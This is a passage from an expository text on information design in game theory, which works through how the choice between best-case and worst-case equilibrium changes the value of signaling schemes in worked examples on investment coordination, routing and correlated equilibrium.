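# Best-Case and Worst-Case Equilibrium Selection in Information Design

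## Why one public signal can leave several equilibria

Information design is the part of game theory that studies what a well-informed party, the designer, should tell the players of a game to influence how they play. The designer can only provide information, and cannot pay the players, give them orders or change the rules. For example, a traffic authority that knows which road has flooded can decide how much to announce, and a regulator that has examined a bank can decide how detailed a grade to publish. The subject grew quickly after *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) solved the case of a single listener. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) surveys the general case, with many listeners who also care what the others do.

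With several players, the same public announcement can leave more than one equilibrium, some good for the designer and some bad. The announcement's value then depends on which equilibrium the analyst assumes. This problem hardly arises with a single listener.

### States, signals and beliefs

The model starts with a *state*, an uncertain fact that affects the players' costs, such as whether a road has flooded or a bank is sound. The players share the same initial probabilities for the states, called the *prior*. Each player chooses from a set of actions and bears a cost that depends on the state, their own action and the other players' actions. The *social cost* is the sum of all players' costs. A public-spirited designer wants to keep it low, though other designers have different aims.

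Before anyone learns the state, the designer publishes a *signaling scheme*, a rule that gives the probability of each signal in each state. Nature draws the state, the rule produces a signal, the players revise their beliefs, and all of them act at once. A *public signal* reaches all players in common. (A designer can also send private signals, which one player sees alone; each player must then guess what the others have heard.)

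The designer commits to the scheme and cannot distort the signal afterwards, which is a strong assumption. A prosecutor who could hide unhelpful results after seeing them would do so, and a sensible judge would discount the results that were disclosed. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption with cases where the rule is fixed first, such as a school that adopts a coarse grading policy, or a medical trial whose sponsor must register the design before enrolling anyone. Bergemann and Morris point out that the designer need not know the state, as long as the signal can depend on it. For example, a doctor who orders a test determines how the result will depend on the illness without knowing whether the patient is ill.

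Kamenica and Gentzkow's leading example has one player, a judge, and two states, guilty and innocent. The prior probability of guilt is 0.3. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and the prosecutor wants a conviction in either state. Suppose the prosecutor commits to an investigation with two possible results, *g* and *i*. If the defendant is guilty, the result is always *g*. If the defendant is innocent, the result is *g* with probability 3/7 and *i* with probability 4/7. The overall probability of *g* is therefore 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

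By Bayes' rule, the judge's new belief that the defendant is guilty, called the *posterior*, is the probability of "guilty and *g*" divided by the probability of *g* after signal *g*, or 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. After *i* the posterior is 0, since no guilty defendant produces *i*. So the judge convicts after *g*, which occurs 60 percent of the time, despite knowing that 70 percent of defendants are innocent. The judge would convict in 30 percent of cases under full disclosure and would never convict if given no information.

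### Splitting the prior

The two posteriors in this example, 0.5 and 0, occur with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, so their average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the prior. The posteriors average to the prior in every signaling scheme, so a signal that sometimes raises the belief must sometimes lower it. A public scheme therefore splits the prior $p_0$ into posteriors $p$ with probabilities $x_p$, where $\sum_p x_p p = p_0$.

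The converse is more useful. Pick any posteriors and any weights that average back to the prior, and some scheme produces exactly that split. The recipe is to send the signal meant to induce $p$, in state $\theta$, with probability

$$\pi(p\mid\theta)=\frac{x_p\,p(\theta)}{p_0(\theta)}.$$

In each state these probabilities add up to one because the posteriors average to the prior. In the judge example, the probability of *i* when the defendant is innocent is 0.4 × 1/0.7 = 4/7.

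Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler proved this result, the *splitting lemma*, in their work on repeated games in which one side knows more than the other. *Markov games with frequent actions and incomplete information* (2013) interprets the lemma as describing exactly how far an informed player can "manipulate" an uninformed player's belief by a public announcement. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) credits Aumann and Maschler with the technique, and Kamenica and Gentzkow with the version that relies on commitment.

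The lemma simplifies the designer's problem to choosing posteriors and their weights, since the wording of the messages doesn't matter.

### The game after the signal

After seeing a public signal, all players hold the same posterior. They then face an ordinary game in which each cost is an average over the states, weighted by that posterior.

Two firms must each decide whether to invest in a joint project, which is either sound or flawed. Staying out costs a firm 2 in lost business. If both invest, each pays 0 when the project is sound and 4 when it is flawed. A firm that invests alone pays 1 more in either state. After a public signal, both firms believe the project is sound with probability 0.6. Investing together then costs each firm 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 on average, and investing alone costs 2.6. In each cell below, firm A's expected cost comes first.

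| | Firm B invests | Firm B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A invests** | 1.6, 1.6 | 2.6, 2 |
| **Firm A stays out** | 2, 2.6 | 2, 2 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a choice for every player such that no player gains by changing only their own. If both firms invest, each has a cost of 1.6, which is less than the 2 it would have by staying out. If both stay out, each has a cost of 2, which is less than the 2.6 it would have by investing alone. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, with social costs of 3.2 and 4. Both are *pure*, meaning that neither firm randomises. There is also a *mixed* equilibrium, in which each firm invests with probability 0.6. Investing then has an expected cost of 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 2.6 = 2, the same as staying out, so neither firm gains by changing its probability. The social cost is again 4.

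More precise news about the project might remove one of these equilibria, but at a belief of 0.6 the two differ in what each firm expects the other to do, not in what the firms believe about the project. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that commitment prevents one familiar kind of coordination failure, in which the listener treats every message as noise. It does so because the published scheme fixes what each signal means, but the scheme does not fix what the firms expect of each other.

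It is not unusual for a game to have several equilibria with different values, and the best and worst equilibrium have been part of game theory almost from the start. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. He noted that in a two-person zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, all equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs, but that "this need not occur in general". Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined an upper and a lower value for each player, which are the most and the least that the player gets in any equilibrium.

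Two small examples in the 1951 paper show what the worst equilibrium can look like. In one, both players get 1 if their choices match and −10 if they do not, like two oncoming drivers who must each pick a side of the road. In the two pure equilibria, the choices match and each player gets 1. In the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses by tossing a fair coin and has an expected payoff of −4.5. An analyst who counts mixed equilibria therefore gets a much lower worst case than one who does not. In the other example, both players get 1 if both choose their first action, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the second action is still an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching alone. Nash gave it as an example of instability, and one can reasonably doubt that sensible players would stay there, but a purely pessimistic analyst still has to count it.

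### Two selection rules

A *selection rule* is an assumption about which equilibrium the players play when there are several. For each posterior $p$, let $E(p)$ be the set of equilibria of the game with expected costs, and let $SC(a,p)$ be the expected social cost of equilibrium $a$. The *best-equilibrium rule* and the *worst-equilibrium rule* attach these costs to $p$:

$$C_{\text{best}}(p)=\min_{a\in E(p)}SC(a,p),\qquad C_{\text{worst}}(p)=\max_{a\in E(p)}SC(a,p).$$

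In a finite game both numbers exist, since Nash showed that the set of equilibria is never empty and that it contains its own limit points. With $C$ standing for either function, the designer's problem is

$$\min\ \sum_p x_p\,C(p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_p x_p\,p=p_0,\quad \sum_p x_p=1,\quad x_p\ge 0.$$

Zhou, Nguyen and Xu (2021), in *Algorithmic Information Design in Multi-Player Games*, state the problem in this form for congestion games, in which the cost of using a road or other resource rises as more players use it. They set $C$ to the lowest equilibrium cost, which they call the convention of the field, because the designer can recommend an equilibrium. If the designer instead assumed the worst equilibrium, $C$ would be the highest equilibrium cost and the constraints would stay the same.

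In the investment game, we can trace the two functions by letting $p$ now be the probability that the project is sound. Investing together costs each firm $4(1-p)$, so it is an equilibrium once $p$ reaches 0.5. Staying out together remains an equilibrium until $p$ passes 0.75, above which a firm would rather invest even if the other stays out.

| Probability that the project is sound | Pure equilibria | Lowest social cost | Highest social cost |
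|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | both stay out | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | both invest; both stay out | 8(1 − *p*) | 4 |
| above 0.75 | both invest | 8(1 − *p*) | 8(1 − *p*) |

The selection rule matters only inside the middle band, where the gap in cost between the bad and good equilibria widens as the news improves. At 0.75, the bad equilibrium has twice the cost of the good one.

Several equilibria cause trouble only if they differ in something the designer cares about. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two drivers, three roads and two equally likely states. In each state, one of the first two roads is good, and its travel cost is 0 for a lone driver and 1 each for two drivers. The other has a cost of 2. The third road always has a cost slightly less than 1.2.

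If the designer reveals the state, both drivers take the good road and the social cost is 2. If the designer reveals nothing, each driver takes a different one of the first two roads at an expected cost of 1, so the total is again 2. The best public scheme leaves the drivers 80 percent sure which road is good. One driver takes that road, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The other would face an expected cost of 1.2 by joining, so takes the third road instead, and the total falls to just under 1.6. Either driver can be the one who takes the third road, so there are two pure equilibria with the same total cost. If only pure equilibria count, as in the paper, worst-case and best-case selection give this signal the same value.

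### The concave envelope

Some designers maximise a payoff instead of minimising a cost. Let $V(p)$ be the designer's highest payoff over all equilibria at posterior $p$ under the best-equilibrium rule, and the lowest under the worst-equilibrium rule. The designer maximises $\sum_p x_p V(p)$ over the same splits, and the solution can be shown graphically.

In the prosecutor example, we can graph the prosecutor's payoff against the probability of guilt, with a conviction worth 1. The payoff is 0 until the belief reaches 0.5, where it jumps to 1 and stays there. The *concave envelope* is the smallest concave function that lies on or above this graph, and it has the shape of a string stretched tightly over the top. It rises in a straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.5, then stays level. At the prior of 0.3, it equals 0.6, which is the value of the best signal. The best signal produces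 posteriors of 0 and 0.5, the points where the sloping part of the envelope meets the graph.

This works because the payoff from a split is the weighted average of the payoffs at its posteriors. Those payoffs all lie on or below the concave envelope, and because the envelope is concave, their average cannot exceed its value at the prior. Splitting the prior into the posteriors where the envelope touches the payoff graph achieves that value. Similar reasoning applies to the repeated games where the idea began. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) explains that an informed player can always ignore her information, and that splitting makes the value of the game concave in the prior. The value is therefore at least the concave envelope of what she gets by ignoring her information.

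For a designer who minimises costs, the relevant curve is the convex envelope of the cost function, the largest convex function that never exceeds it. If the cost function were convex, no signal could do better than revealing nothing. Zhou and colleagues show that the lowest equilibrium cost need not be convex, so a signal can lower the expected cost, and the best signal can be hard to compute.

With a single player, the choice of selection rule makes little difference. At a belief of exactly 0.5 the judge is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts. If she acquitted, the prosecutor would aim for a belief of 0.51 instead and win with probability 0.3/0.51, or about 0.588. The prosecutor could get arbitrarily close to 0.6 by aiming closer to 0.5, but could not reach it, so the only loss from pessimism is that a best signal no longer exists. Bergemann and Morris accordingly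 treat selection as mere tie-breaking with one player but as centrally important with many. In the two-firm example, raising the firms' belief slightly, from 0.6 to 0.61, does not rule out the bad equilibrium, which survives up to 0.75.

Kamenica and Gentzkow extend their method to many listeners with public signals by computing "the outcome" at each common posterior. At 0.6 the two firms have no single outcome without a selection rule, and papers use different rules. The working-paper abstract of Bergemann and Morris (2017), *Information Design*, includes the best-equilibrium rule in its definition of the field, in which the designer looks for the information and the equilibrium that together serve the designer best. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) likewise assumes the equilibrium that is best for everyone involved after every posterior. *Robust Information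 Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026) instead assumes the equilibrium with the fewest cooperators, so that its results hold even if agents fail to coordinate. *Informational Puts* (2024) states the designer's problem separately under each rule.

The signal changes what the players believe, and the selection rule determines which equilibrium they play given those beliefs, so a designer cannot pick good posteriors without some view of the selection rule. If the designer wants the two firms to invest and trusts them to play the good equilibrium, a posterior of 0.5 is enough. A designer who fears the bad equilibrium needs a posterior above 0.75, and from a low prior Bayes' rule allows such high posteriors less often. How much the best signal and its value depend on the assumed equilibrium varies a good deal from game to game.

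## Two small games solved under both rules

Two games from the literature are small enough to solve by hand under both selection rules. In the first, two firms each want to do what the other does, and in the second, two drivers want to avoid each other.

### The investment game

*On Information Design in Games* (Mathevet, Perego and Taneva, 2020) extends the concave envelope to games with several players, in a form that works under various selection rules, and applies it to a game between two firms. Each firm invests or stays out. The state θ is 2 when conditions are good and −1 when they are bad. If both firms invest, each gets a payoff of θ. A firm that invests alone gets θ − 1, and a firm that stays out gets 0.

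| | Firm B invests | Firm B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A invests** | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| **Firm A stays out** | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

Let *m* be the firms' shared belief that conditions are good. The expected state is then 2*m* − (1 − *m*) = 3*m* − 1, which is also each firm's payoff if both invest. A firm that stays out gets 0, so joint investment is an equilibrium when *m* is at least 1/3. A firm that invested alone would get 3*m* − 2, so joint refusal is an equilibrium when *m* is at most 2/3. Between 1/3 and 2/3, either equilibrium could occur.

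Suppose the designer earns 1 for each firm that invests, so 2 if both invest. Under the best-equilibrium rule, the designer's payoff jumps from 0 to 2 when the belief reaches 1/3. Under the worst-equilibrium rule, the payoff stays at 0 until the belief exceeds 2/3, then jumps to 2.

There is also a mixed equilibrium inside the band, in which each firm invests with probability 2 − 3*m*. Firms invest less often in this equilibrium when the news is better, because each must stay indifferent between investing and not investing. The designer's expected payoff is 4 − 6*m*, which lies between 0 and 2, so including this equilibrium changes neither the best case nor the worst.

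The concave envelopes follow directly. Under the best-equilibrium rule, the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 2 at belief 1/3, a slope of 6. Under the worst-equilibrium rule, the line has to reach as far as 2/3, so its slope is 3. With *m* now standing for the prior, the best values from public signals are

$$W_{\text{best}}(m)=\min(6m,\,2),\qquad W_{\text{worst}}(m)=\min(3m,\,2).$$

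For priors up to 1/3, an optimistic designer expects exactly twice as much as a pessimistic one. The gap is widest at a prior of 1/3, where the values are 2 and 1, and it closes at 2/3.

The selection rule matters even at priors where the game has only one equilibrium, because the optimistic and pessimistic designers disagree about which equilibrium would follow a signal. At a prior of 0.2, both firms stay out under either rule if they hear nothing. An optimistic designer would raise the belief to 1/3 with probability 0.6 and expect a payoff of 1.2. A pessimistic designer would raise it to just above 2/3, which Bayes' rule allows only with probability 0.3, and expect a payoff of 0.6.

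### Four policies at even odds

Now let the prior be 1/2, and suppose the designer always sends a favourable report when conditions are good. When they are bad, the designer sends the same report with probability β and an unfavourable one otherwise. The favourable report then has probability (1 + β)/2, and firms that receive it believe conditions are good with probability 1/(1 + β). Setting β = 0 gives full disclosure, and β = 1 gives silence, since the report is then always favourable.

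Under the best-equilibrium rule, both firms invest after every favourable report, because the belief never falls below 1/2. The designer earns 2 × (1 + β)/2 = 1 + β, which is highest under silence. Under the worst-equilibrium rule, the designer also earns 1 + β if β is below 1/2, which keeps the belief above 2/3. If β is 1/2 or higher, it is an equilibrium for both firms to refuse to invest after the favourable report, and the designer earns nothing.

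The table also includes one policy from outside this family, a two-grade report that moves the belief to 1/3 or to just above 2/3 with roughly equal probability.

| Policy at prior 1/2 | Beliefs it produces | Best-equilibrium rule | Worst-equilibrium rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1/2 | 2 | 0 |
| Favourable report, β just below 1/2 | 0, or just above 2/3 | about 1.5 | about 1.5 |
| Full disclosure | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
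| Two-grade report | 1/3, or just above 2/3 | 2 | about 1 |

With β just below 1/2, the favourable report raises the belief above 2/3 about three quarters of the time, which gives the value of 1.5. Silence beats this report under the best-equilibrium rule but is the worst policy in the table under the worst-equilibrium rule. Full disclosure is a poor choice under the first rule but much better than silence under the second. The rule therefore changes the best attainable value (2 or about 1.5), the policy a designer should choose, and the ranking of the policies.

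A designer who relies on the best-equilibrium rule alone has no reason to prefer either the two-grade report or silence, because the rule rates them exactly equal. But if the firms play the bad equilibrium, the two-grade report still secures about 1, while silence secures nothing. At a belief of exactly 1/3 the firms are indifferent about joint investment, but the designer can aim for 0.34 instead and lose almost nothing in the worst case.

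For an assumption between the two rules, suppose that whenever both pure equilibria exist, the firms invest jointly with probability λ and otherwise both stay out. Silence is then worth 2λ, the two-grade report about 1 + λ, and the favourable report about 1.5. Silence never beats the two-grade report, since λ is at most 1. The favourable report is best when λ is below 1/2, and the two-grade report when λ is above 1/2. No other public signal does better, because the highest points on the designer's payoff graph are at beliefs of 0, 1/3 and just above 2/3. A designer can therefore gain by taking some risk on the good equilibrium without being certain of it, but should not choose silence even when very confident.

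A designer who expects the worst equilibrium does not always gain from disclosure. At a prior of 0.7, if the designer discloses nothing, both firms invest in the only equilibrium, which is worth 2 to the designer under either rule. Suppose the designer releases a report that moves the belief to 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability. The report doesn't change the designer's payoff under the best-equilibrium rule, but halves it under the worst-equilibrium rule because at 0.6 the firms might both stay out. Full disclosure would be worth 1.4 under either rule.

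Larger models show a false optimism similar to the one about silence. *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* compares the two approaches in simulated vaccination and technology-adoption problems. In both, the welfare predicted by assuming the best equilibrium is systematically higher than the welfare that would result if agents played the worst one. This is expected in theory, because the designs that assume the best equilibrium only require each agent to be willing to cooperate if the others do. The size of the overstatement depends on the model.

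### A value that no signal attains

The entry is "about 1.5" because 1.5 is a supremum, a ceiling that the designer can approach as closely as desired but not reach. In the favourable-report family, the pessimist's payoff is 1 + β for every β below 1/2, so the designer can earn 1.49 with β = 0.49 or 1.499 with β = 0.499. At β = 1/2, the belief after a favourable report is exactly 2/3, and a firm that expects the other to stay out is indifferent. Joint refusal is therefore still an equilibrium, and the payoff drops to 0.

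The best-equilibrium rule has no such problem in this game. Joint investment is an equilibrium as long as each firm does at least as well by investing as by staying out, and this weak inequality still holds at the boundary. Ruling out joint refusal requires some firm to do strictly better by investing alone, which no firm does at the boundary.

Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, meet the same difficulty in a general class of coordination games with two actions per player. The set of outcomes that a designer can secure in the worst equilibrium does not, in general, contain all its limit points, so they define an optimal outcome as the best one in the set with its limit points added. The designer can get arbitrarily close to this optimum, but perhaps no single signaling scheme achieves it.

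With a single listener, this is nearly a mathematical nicety, because a prosecutor who aims for a slightly higher belief loses almost nothing. Staying just below the ceiling loses just as little here, but a designer who computes the limiting policy and uses it exactly gets 0 in the worst case instead of 1.5.

Small errors about the game can do the same damage. Suppose a firm that invests alone loses 1.05 relative to joint investment, instead of 1. Joint refusal then remains an equilibrium up to a belief of 2.05/3, or about 0.683. The policy with β = 0.49 produces a belief of only 0.671, so its worst case is 0. With β = 0.4, the belief is about 0.714, which is safe as long as the loss from investing alone is below about 1.14. This policy gives up a tenth of a unit compared with the ceiling, but a designer who plans for the worst case would be sensible to leave some margin like this.

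The two thresholds are easier to interpret when the firms have different costs. Morris and colleagues use a variant in which investing costs one firm 7 and the other 8. A firm that invests gets 3 if the other also invests, and 9 if the state is good. The high-cost firm determines the best-case threshold, because joint investment is an equilibrium once that firm is willing to join in, which requires 9*m* + 3 ≥ 8, or *m* ≥ 5/9. The low-cost firm determines the worst-case threshold, because joint refusal stops being an equilibrium once that firm would invest alone, which requires 9*m* > 7, or *m* > 7/9. The high-cost firm then invests too, because it expects the low-cost firm to invest.

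With equally likely states and the same payment of 1 per investing firm, the best public signal in this variant is worth 1.8 under the best-equilibrium rule. Under the worst-equilibrium rule, the ceiling is about 1.29. Silence is worth 0 under either rule this time, because the prior of 1/2 is below 5/9. Morris and colleagues consider a public signal that moves the belief to 2/3, which is inside the band. Each firm then strictly prefers to do what the other does, so the signal alone does not determine whether they invest.

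### Two drivers and three roads

In the investment game's bad equilibrium, the players fail to act together. In the routing example of Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, the two drivers do badly when they make the same choice.

Recall that the good road costs a lone driver 0 and two drivers 1 each, while the bad road costs 2 per driver. Let the third road cost 1.2 − ε, where ε is a small positive number. The designer wants a low total cost. After the 80 percent signal, each driver faces these expected costs:

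| Road | Cost if alone | Cost if shared |
|---|---|---|
| Road named by the signal | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Other uncertain road | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Third road | 1.2 − ε | 1.2 − ε |

Neither driver should take the uncertain road that was not named, since the third road always has a lower cost. The only pure equilibria are therefore the two in which one driver takes the named road and the other takes the third road. Both have a total cost of 1.6 − ε, so the best and worst pure equilibrium costs are equal.

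To see why 80 percent is the right amount of information, let *p* be the probability that the named road is good, and round the third road's cost to 1.2.

| Belief *p* | Pure equilibrium | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | one driver on each uncertain road | 2 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | one on the named road, one on the third road | 3.2 − 2*p* |
| above 0.8 | both on the named road | 4 − 2*p* |

More accurate news helps at first, because the driver who takes the named road is less likely to find it bad. But once the belief passes 0.8, the other driver would rather share the named road than take the third one. The total jumps from about 1.6 to about 2.4, then falls to 2 as the drivers become certain.

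The jump occurs at exactly *p* = 0.8 + ε, where the driver on the third road is indifferent. Under the best-equilibrium rule, the designer can go right up to that point and reduce the total to 1.6 − 3ε. Under the worst-equilibrium rule, the same belief gives a total of nearly 2.4 even if only pure equilibria count, because both drivers taking the named road is now also a pure equilibrium. The two rules therefore give the same limiting value, but the designer again cannot attain it under the worst-equilibrium rule. Stopping short of the jump again raises the total only slightly, to about 1.64 with a signal that is right 78 percent of the time.

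### Counting mixed equilibria

Zhou and colleagues consider only pure equilibria, reasoning that a congestion game always has at least one and that players more naturally adopt a pure equilibrium where it exists. The convention is reasonable, but a strict pessimist would not accept it, and the choice matters a great deal in this game.

We can work out the mixed equilibrium after the 80 percent signal in a few lines. Suppose each driver takes the named road with probability *q* and the third road otherwise. A driver on the named road then expects to pay 0.4 when alone and 1.2 when sharing, or 0.4 + 0.8*q* on average. For the drivers to randomise, this has to equal the cost of the third road:

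$$0.4+0.8q=1.2-\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q=1-1.25\,\varepsilon.$$

The expected total is 2.4 − 2ε, or 1.2 − ε for each driver. If ε is 0.01, the total is 2.38 and each driver takes the named road 98.75 percent of the time, so both nearly always end up on the same road. The signal was supposed to reduce the total from 2 to 1.6, but it raised it to about 2.4.

Full disclosure avoids this risk. When the drivers know which road is good, its cost to each driver is at most 1 even if they share it, which is less than the cost of any alternative. Each driver therefore takes it regardless of what the other does, so there is only one equilibrium, pure or mixed, and the total cost is 2.

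In the worst case, full disclosure does better than any other public signal. For every belief *p* from 0.2 − ε to 0.8 + ε, the game has a mixed equilibrium in which each driver's cost is 1.2 − ε. No driver can have a higher cost in any equilibrium, because the third road is always available. For beliefs above 0.8 + ε, both drivers take the favoured road and their total cost is 4 − 2*p*, which is above 2 unless they are certain. The same reasoning applies below 0.2 − ε with the roads reversed. The highest total equilibrium cost therefore exceeds 2 at every belief short of certainty, so only full disclosure keeps it at 2. Under the best-equilibrium rule, full disclosure is no better than revealing nothing.

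One objection to counting the mixed equilibrium is that each driver must randomise with exactly the right probability, for no reason except to keep the other indifferent. But the pure equilibria also require one driver to accept a cost of about 1.2 while the other's is 0.4, and the public signal doesn't assign these roles. The driver on the third road would lose only ε by switching to the named road, so the incentive to stay there is tiny.

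If the drivers have settled roles, perhaps because they make the same trip every morning, the pure equilibria seem the better prediction. Two strangers who hear the same radio announcement have no obvious way to arrive at different choices, so the mixed equilibrium looks more plausible for them. The designer's policy therefore depends on whether the drivers have settled roles, which the cost table doesn't show.

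### Telling only one driver

The designer can avoid the question of which equilibrium the drivers will play by using a private signal. Suppose the designer tells one driver which road is good and tells the other nothing, and both drivers know the arrangement.

The informed driver takes the good road, since it costs at most 1 and every other road costs more. The uninformed driver can work this out. An uncertain road is equally likely to be good, with the informed driver on it, or bad, so the expected cost of taking one is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. The third road costs 1.2 − ε, so the uninformed driver takes it. The informed driver is then alone on the good road at a cost of 0, and the total cost is 1.2 − ε.

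Each step of this argument eliminates choices that are strictly worse than another, so only one equilibrium remains, even counting mixed ones, and there is no need to assume that the drivers pick a good one. The conclusion would also hold if the numbers changed slightly, because the informed driver prefers the good road by at least 0.2 − ε and the uninformed driver prefers the third road by 0.3 + ε. The total is the lowest possible in either state, even for a designer who could assign the drivers to roads. Putting both on the good road would give a total of 2, as would putting one on each uncertain road.

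| Policy | Best equilibrium | Worst pure equilibrium | Worst equilibrium, mixed included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 2 | 2 | about 2.4 |
| 80 percent signal | about 1.6 | about 1.6 | about 2.4 |
| Full disclosure | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Inform one driver | about 1.2 | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |

The arrangement is unequal, and the uninformed driver's cost is about 0.2 higher than under full disclosure. A designer concerned about this inequality could toss a coin to decide whom to inform, and tell both drivers the result. Before the toss, each driver's expected cost is about 0.6, compared with 1 under full disclosure.

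The private signal works because it gives the drivers different reasons to choose different roads, which a public announcement about the roads cannot do. Private signals can also raise the worst-case value in the investment game, though the firms there need a reason to make the same choice. In the road game, a designer restricted to public announcements could also announce which driver should take which road. The 80 percent signal would then come with a recommended equilibrium that neither driver gains by leaving, and the case for a total of 1.6 would depend on whether the drivers follow the recommendation.

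## The best-equilibrium rule and the designer as recommender

The traffic authority could attach an instruction to its 80 percent signal, telling driver 1 to take the named road and driver 2 to take the third road. The usual defence of the best-equilibrium rule is that a designer can always add such an instruction. This defence grew out of older work on mediators, who suggest actions to players but cannot enforce them.

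### Suggestions that players want to follow

Aumann (1974) introduced the *correlated equilibrium* in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*. A retrospective of the same title by Forges and Ray (2024) traces the idea to Aumann's decision to let play depend on events outside the game, about which the players have private information. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) gives a simpler definition. Chance draws a combination of actions, and each player hears only their own action, as a suggestion. The rule for drawing combinations is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by departing from a suggestion while the others follow theirs.

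Aumann illustrates this with the game of chicken, in which each of two players either yields or goes ahead. Player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Player 1 goes** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two pure Nash equilibria, one player yields and the other goes, for a total payoff of 9. In the mixed equilibrium, each player gets 4⅔. A mediator could instead draw one of the three cells other than (0, 0), each with probability 1/3, and privately tell each player what to do. A player who hears "go" knows that the other heard "yield", and gets 7 by obeying or 6 by yielding. A player who hears "yield" thinks the other is equally likely to have heard either word, and gets 4 on average by obeying or 3.5 by going. Both therefore obey, and each expects 5, which is more than the average payoff per player under any mixture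 of the Nash equilibria.

The mediator could raise each player's expected payoff to 5.25 by drawing the cell where both yield with probability 1/2 and each of the other two cells with probability 1/4. But a player told to yield would then be indifferent between obeying and disobeying.

These suggestions contain no information about payoffs, so the players can ignore them and play any equilibrium of the original game. A mediator who knows no more than the players can therefore improve the best equilibrium but not the worst one.

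Aumann (1987) also derives correlated equilibrium without a mediator. If the players share a prior, and it is common knowledge that each maximises their expected payoff given what they know, then their play must form a correlated equilibrium. The theorem does not determine which one, so it does not support the assumption that players reach the best one.

Roger Myerson developed the mediator's role in work from the 1980s and early 1990s. As Bergemann and Morris describe it, Myerson's mediator can collect private information from some players and pass it to others, but cannot control what the players do. Bergemann and Morris define information design as the same problem, except that the designer may also have information that none of the players has.

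### Obedience as an inequality

Let $\sigma(a\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the designer recommends the combination of actions $a$ in state $\theta$. Write $a_i$ for player $i$'s part and $a_{-i}$ for everyone else's, and let $u_i$ be player $i$'s payoff. The recommendations satisfy *obedience* if, for every player $i$, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$,

$$\sum_{a_{-i},\,\theta} p_0(\theta)\,\sigma(a_i,a_{-i}\mid\theta)\,\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i},\theta)-u_i(a_i',a_{-i},\theta)\big]\ \ge\ 0.$$

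The bracket is the gain from obeying instead of switching to $a_i'$. The weights in front reflect what the player learns from the recommendation about the state and about what the others have heard. Strictly, the weights should be conditional probabilities, but using those would only divide the sum by the probability of hearing $a_i$, which does not change its sign.

A rule $\sigma$ that satisfies all these inequalities is a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*, a concept that Bergemann and Morris defined in 2016. If there is only one state, it reduces to Aumann's correlated equilibrium. The inequalities and the designer's expected payoff are both linear in $\sigma$, so finding the best obedient rule is a linear program.

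In the investment game at a prior of 0.2, suppose the designer always recommends investing when conditions are good, and does so with probability β when they are bad. Both firms hear the same recommendation. If both invest, each gets 2 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, so obedience requires 0.2 × 2 − 0.8β ≥ 0, or β ≤ 1/2. At β = 1/2, the firms invest with probability 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and the designer's expected payoff is 1.2, which matches the concave envelope's value. The obedience condition ensures that a firm told to invest is willing to do so if it expects the other to invest, but not necessarily if it expects the other to stay out.

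### Why recommendations are enough

A designer could send any kind of message, such as a grade, a map or a forecast. The *revelation argument* shows that under the best-equilibrium rule, the designer can do just as well by sending only recommendations.

Take any messages and any equilibrium of the game that follows. Let $\phi(m\mid\theta)$ be the probability of the messages $m$ in state $\theta$, and let $b_j(a_j\mid m_j)$ be the probability that player $j$ takes action $a_j$ after message $m_j$. If player $i$ sometimes takes $a_i$ after $m_i$, then $a_i$ must be a best reply there:

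$$\sum_{\theta,\,m_{-i},\,a_{-i}} p_0(\theta)\,\phi(m_i,m_{-i}\mid\theta)\prod_{j\ne i}b_j(a_j\mid m_j)\,\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i},\theta)-u_i(a_i',a_{-i},\theta)\big]\ \ge\ 0.$$

Multiply this by $b_i(a_i\mid m_i)$ and add up over all the messages $m_i$. The result is the obedience inequality for

$$\sigma(a\mid\theta)=\sum_m \phi(m\mid\theta)\prod_j b_j(a_j\mid m_j).$$

So the designer can carry out the players' strategies for them and tell each player only the resulting action. A player who hears $a_i$ no longer knows which message led to it, but $a_i$ was a best reply given every message that could have led to it, so it is still a best reply on average over those messages. Conversely, if a rule satisfies obedience, obeying it is an equilibrium.

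Aumann used the same reasoning in 1987 to show that the new definition of correlated equilibrium allows the same outcomes as the 1974 one, in which players could learn more than their own suggested action. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove the one-listener version. In their example, the prosecutor's two results amount to the recommendations "convict" and "acquit".

### How a recommendation can let the bad equilibrium back in

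The proof shows only that one equilibrium under the original messages remains an equilibrium under the new ones. The new messages can also create equilibria that did not exist under the original messages.

In the investment game with a prior of 0.6, joint investment and joint refusal are both equilibria if the designer discloses nothing. Now suppose that when conditions are good, firm A privately receives a favourable report with probability 1/2, and otherwise hears nothing. Firm B never hears anything, and both firms know the arrangement.

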